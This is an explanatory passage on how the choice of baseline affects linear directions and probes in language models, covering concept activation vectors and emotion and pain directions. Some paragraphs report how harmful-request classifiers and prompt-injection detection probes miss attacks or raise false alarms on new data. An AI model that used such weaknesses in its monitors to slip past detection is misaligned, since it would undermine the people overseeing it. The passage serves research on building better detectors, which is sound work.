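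Both classifiers correctly classify the averages they were built from, so accuracy on the two training poles is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of text. A useful test of a love direction would include texts that are excited, sad or merely polite. Xu and Sun's competing-target test applies the same principle to steering by comparing a vector with one for a rival concept.

If the score is cosine similarity, $c$ can also change the ranking, because cosine similarity divides by the length of $x-c$. With nothing subtracted, the loving text has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the love-minus-hate direction, and the affectionate note has 0.10. Subtracting the neutral average from both raises these to 0.64 and 0.99, so the affectionate note ranks first.

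### Texts from outside the training sets

Real classifiers make similar mistakes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested truth directions on statements that a model has no information about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," where both places are invented. One of their methods uses an antonym baseline, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They also let it label a statement as neither true nor false unless exactly one of the two labels passed a statistical test. Across 16 open models, this method and two similar ones still often confidently labelled the invented statements as true or false.

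Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a separate direction for each of the three classes against the other two, so the baseline for truth included invented statements as well as false ones. This worked better, and the directions for true and false were not exact opposites. An antonym baseline could not have shown this, because swapping its poles only reverses the sign. However, the invented statements all contain made-up names, so the direction for them may partly detect unfamiliar words.

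The zero point shifts easily, as classifiers for harmful requests show. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of four models. The 450 training prompts use alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The classifier's score is $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ is the direction and $b$ takes the place of $-v\cdot c$.

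On prompts from other sources, with the default cutoff, the classifiers flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Moving the cutoff would not fully solve this, because the AUC for telling those requests from toxic ones was only 0.67 to 0.84.

Tsatsos also applied the classifiers, unchanged, to distilled versions of the same models, which were further trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The AUC on these prompts changed by no more than 0.042, so the ranking had hardly deteriorated. But the scores had shifted relative to the cutoff, and the classifiers now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming requests. Changing the dataset had a similar effect on the original models. A cutoff that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the training collection caught only 19% to 34%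 of toxic requests elsewhere.

A better baseline can improve how a classifier ranks texts but make its cutoff worse. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies classifiers that detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. In the applications used for training, matching the negative examples closely to the attacks reduced false alarms from 80% to 17% on harmless twins and from 98% to 11% on harmless look-alikes.

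In new applications, the classifier with matched negatives also ranked attacks above their harmless counterparts more reliably, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78. But its scores were lower overall, so at the default cutoff it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard classifier caught 95%. Someone who compared only these catch rates would choose the classifier that ranks attacks less reliably. Tsatsos recommends resetting the cutoff for each new dataset, which takes much less work than finding a new direction.

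### Concept activation vectors

Researchers working on image models faced the choice between a general and a specific baseline several years before activation steering. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors to identify which concepts an image classifier relies on. To make a vector for stripes, one collects photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. The random photos play much the same role as a corpus mean.

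Kim and colleagues used the vector to test whether stripes make the model more likely to classify a photo as a zebra. They calculated the fraction of zebra photos for which a small step along the vector would raise the zebra score. This fraction is based on the slope of the score, so it depends on the direction but not on $c$.

They also proposed relative vectors, which contrast a concept with an alternative, such as brown hair with black hair. A relative vector measures whether an image is closer to one concept than to the other, but not whether either is present, so a photo of a bald man would still get a score. For stripes, they used dotted and meshed textures together as the negative examples. This baseline is close to a concept-set mean and should cancel what textured images have in common.

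Kim and colleagues also sorted images by their similarity to a vector, which is a form of reading. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the three most similar were pinstripes. The photos of chief executives presumably contained many suits, and suits remained in the vector as part of the concept.

Random photos also add noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the vectors falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. This matches the baseline's term in the earlier formula for the variance of a difference of means. Even when $N$ is large, the fraction of zebra photos with a positive slope may remain unstable, because a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of slopes close to zero.

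To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically trained each one 500 times with different random photos and kept a result only if the average fraction differed significantly from 0.5. This removes results that come from one unlucky set of random photos, but it can't remove the effect of the suits, which would be present in every run.

### Love minus Hate as a measure of pleasantness

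*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 forum study, tested how well an antonym pair reads a related concept. The dataset pairs everyday events, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting to wear a mask at a nursing home or at a pet store. The study used Llama-2-7b-chat and placed each event in a prompt about the amount of happiness in a scenario. One direction came from placing "Love" and "Hate" separately in the same prompt and subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". Other directions came from thousands of training examples.

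The test is to pick the more pleasant of two events, so $c$ cancels and the results measure only ranking. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier trained on labelled pairs, reached at most about 83% accuracy. Love minus Hate reached about 78% with no training data. Random directions reached about 60%, partly because the study flipped every direction to point towards the more pleasant events.

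To test steering, the study added and subtracted each direction, scaled to the same length, and compared how positive the resulting texts were. Most directions worked, including Love minus Hate. Logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later layers, although it was the best at ranking. It may have relied on features that happen to accompany pleasantness in the dataset but have little influence on what the model writes.

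The last test removed each direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on fresh examples. If the direction contained most of the information about pleasantness, the new classifier should fail. Removing Love minus Hate or the logistic regression direction had no noticeable effect. Removing the difference of means between the more and less pleasant events worked much better, about as well as LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. Without this difference, the two groups have the same average, so no linear classifier can separate them on the data used to compute the direction. Removing the main axis of the differences within pairs also worked well.

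Love is related to pleasantness but isn't the same thing. A direction that points roughly the right way can still rank events and steer text, but removing the concept requires a much closer match. However, the study doesn't compare an antonym baseline with a neutral one, because Love minus Hate and the difference of means both contrast opposites. They differ mainly in how much data they use and how directly that data concerns pleasantness.

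### Emotion scores and sentiment

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) asked whether emotion directions can show if a text is positive or negative. They used 7,417 labelled comments to build directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each direction was the average for one emotion minus the average of the other seven. They made a second version with the neutral-text cleanup.

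The cleanup made the directions much better at detecting emotions. On held-out comments, the average AUC across layers and emotions rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one.

To detect sentiment, Khan and colleagues gave a text's eight emotion scores to a logistic regression trained on sentiment labels. They tested it on tweets and on sentences from film reviews. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, along with the results for random directions and for the whole activation:

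| Model and texts | Raw directions | Cleaned directions | Random directions | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 88.66 | 87.99 | 53.11 | 91.70 |
| 3B, tweets | 90.70 | 90.09 | 54.22 | 93.46 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 81.88 | 81.77 | 63.08 | 89.11 |
| 3B, film reviews | 79.13 | 78.21 | 62.00 | 91.28 |

The emotion scores contain a lot of information about sentiment, but the cleanup slightly lowered accuracy in all four cases. The AUC barely changed and rose in only one case.

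The reason may be that the emotion test uses each direction by itself, while the sentiment test combines eight. At the layers used for the sentiment test, a single axis accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral comments, so the cleanup removed only that axis. A small component along it can swamp the score from a single direction. If $n$ is a text's position on the axis, each raw score contains a term $a_e n$, where $a_e$ depends on the emotion. A logistic regression with weights $w_e$ can eliminate the nuisance by choosing weights for which

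$$\sum_e w_e a_e = 0 .$$

A classifier trained on labelled examples can do much of the cleanup itself and set its own zero point. A flawed baseline may therefore do little harm when a trained classifier combines several scores, but it may do much more when someone reads one score directly.

Other results fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues combined the emotions into one direction by subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotions from the average of four pleasant ones. Its cosine similarity with a direction built from sentiment labels rose from 0.04–0.23 before the cleanup to 0.55–0.72 after it. Steering with the raw version changed the model's sentiment judgements less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, while the cleaned version changed them more in every test.

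One of their comparisons shows how much accuracy can depend on the zero point alone. They asked the model for the sentiment of each text and measured how much more probable the answer "positive" was than "negative". They then trained a classifier on this difference alone, which can move the cutoff but not usefully reorder the texts. On film reviews, this raised the larger model's accuracy from 80.96% to 91.34%. Adding the raw emotion scores raised it only to 91.44%. The smaller model's cutoff was already well placed, and the classifier slightly lowered its accuracy, from 89.32% to 89.14%.

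A classifier can succeed using the emotion directions even if the model itself doesn't use them. When Khan and colleagues removed these directions from the activations, the models' accuracy in classifying tweets fell further than after random removals of the same size, by 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger one. For film reviews the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

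### The same tests without a language model

A direction can also track the words that accompany a concept rather than the concept itself. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the story writer never to name the emotion or use its synonyms. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether this instruction is enough by repeating the analysis with static word vectors.

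A static word vector summarises which other words tend to appear near a given word. Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, written by another model under the same ban, and represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order and context. Barenholtz then subtracted the average of the other emotions and applied the neutral-text cleanup, as in the original method.

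The resulting directions separated each emotion from the others with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics, depending on which set of word vectors Barenholtz used. They gave the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Directions built only from the names of the emotions reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. In a separate test on online comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

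Subtracting the average of the other emotions can't remove the influence of words tied to one emotion, such as "funeral" and "coffin" in stories about grief. Even with a better baseline, a direction may therefore track vocabulary. These results don't show that language models only track vocabulary, and Barenholtz did not have the original stories or Claude's activations for a direct comparison.

Word vectors even reproduce some effects of changing the baseline. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, built pain directions for 25 open models by subtracting the average over five kinds of control sentence: fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations and neutral statements. They built the fear direction against neutral sentences alone, then repeated the comparison with a common baseline. Barenholtz did the same with word vectors. The table gives the cosine similarity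 between pain and fear:

| Baseline | Language models | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral for fear | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Neutral for both | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Controls for both | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

With a neutral baseline, the pain direction is very similar to the fear direction, so a detector that uses it would probably give frightened texts high scores. Subtracting controls that include fear makes the two directions look almost unrelated. The same shift occurs in word vectors, so the low similarity is not evidence that the models contain a representation specific to pain.

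Language models' pain directions were better than word vectors at separating new pain sentences from the controls, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 against 0.85 to 0.88. The gap seems to be wider for intense positive experiences, which were not among the controls. Word vectors separated these from pain with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The love-minus-neutral direction had a similar problem, giving high scores to excitement as well as love.

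Tagliabue and colleagues also scored 420 conversations. Those with harm directed at the model averaged 0.43, ordinary conversations −0.35, and conversations about a user's suffering −0.60. Zero is the average of the whole collection, just over half of which concerns harm to the model, so a negative score doesn't mean that pain is absent. But the order of the scores doesn't depend on the zero point. Conversations in which users described physical pain scored lowest of all 21 categories, below casual chat, which would be odd for a general pain detector. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction responds to harm to the model and not to suffering the model observes, though they acknowledge that it could represent the pain of whoever speaks next.

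Word vectors mostly did not reproduce this pattern. The gap between harm to the model and a user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 in four sets of word vectors.

Keeping the words almost constant gives a more direct test. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This hardly changes the average of the word vectors, but it lowered the pain score in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult. Scores for fear and negative emotion fell much less. The direction therefore responds to more than vocabulary. The test doesn't settle whose pain the direction represents, because a user who insults themselves may also seem to be suffering, which by itself lowers the pain score.
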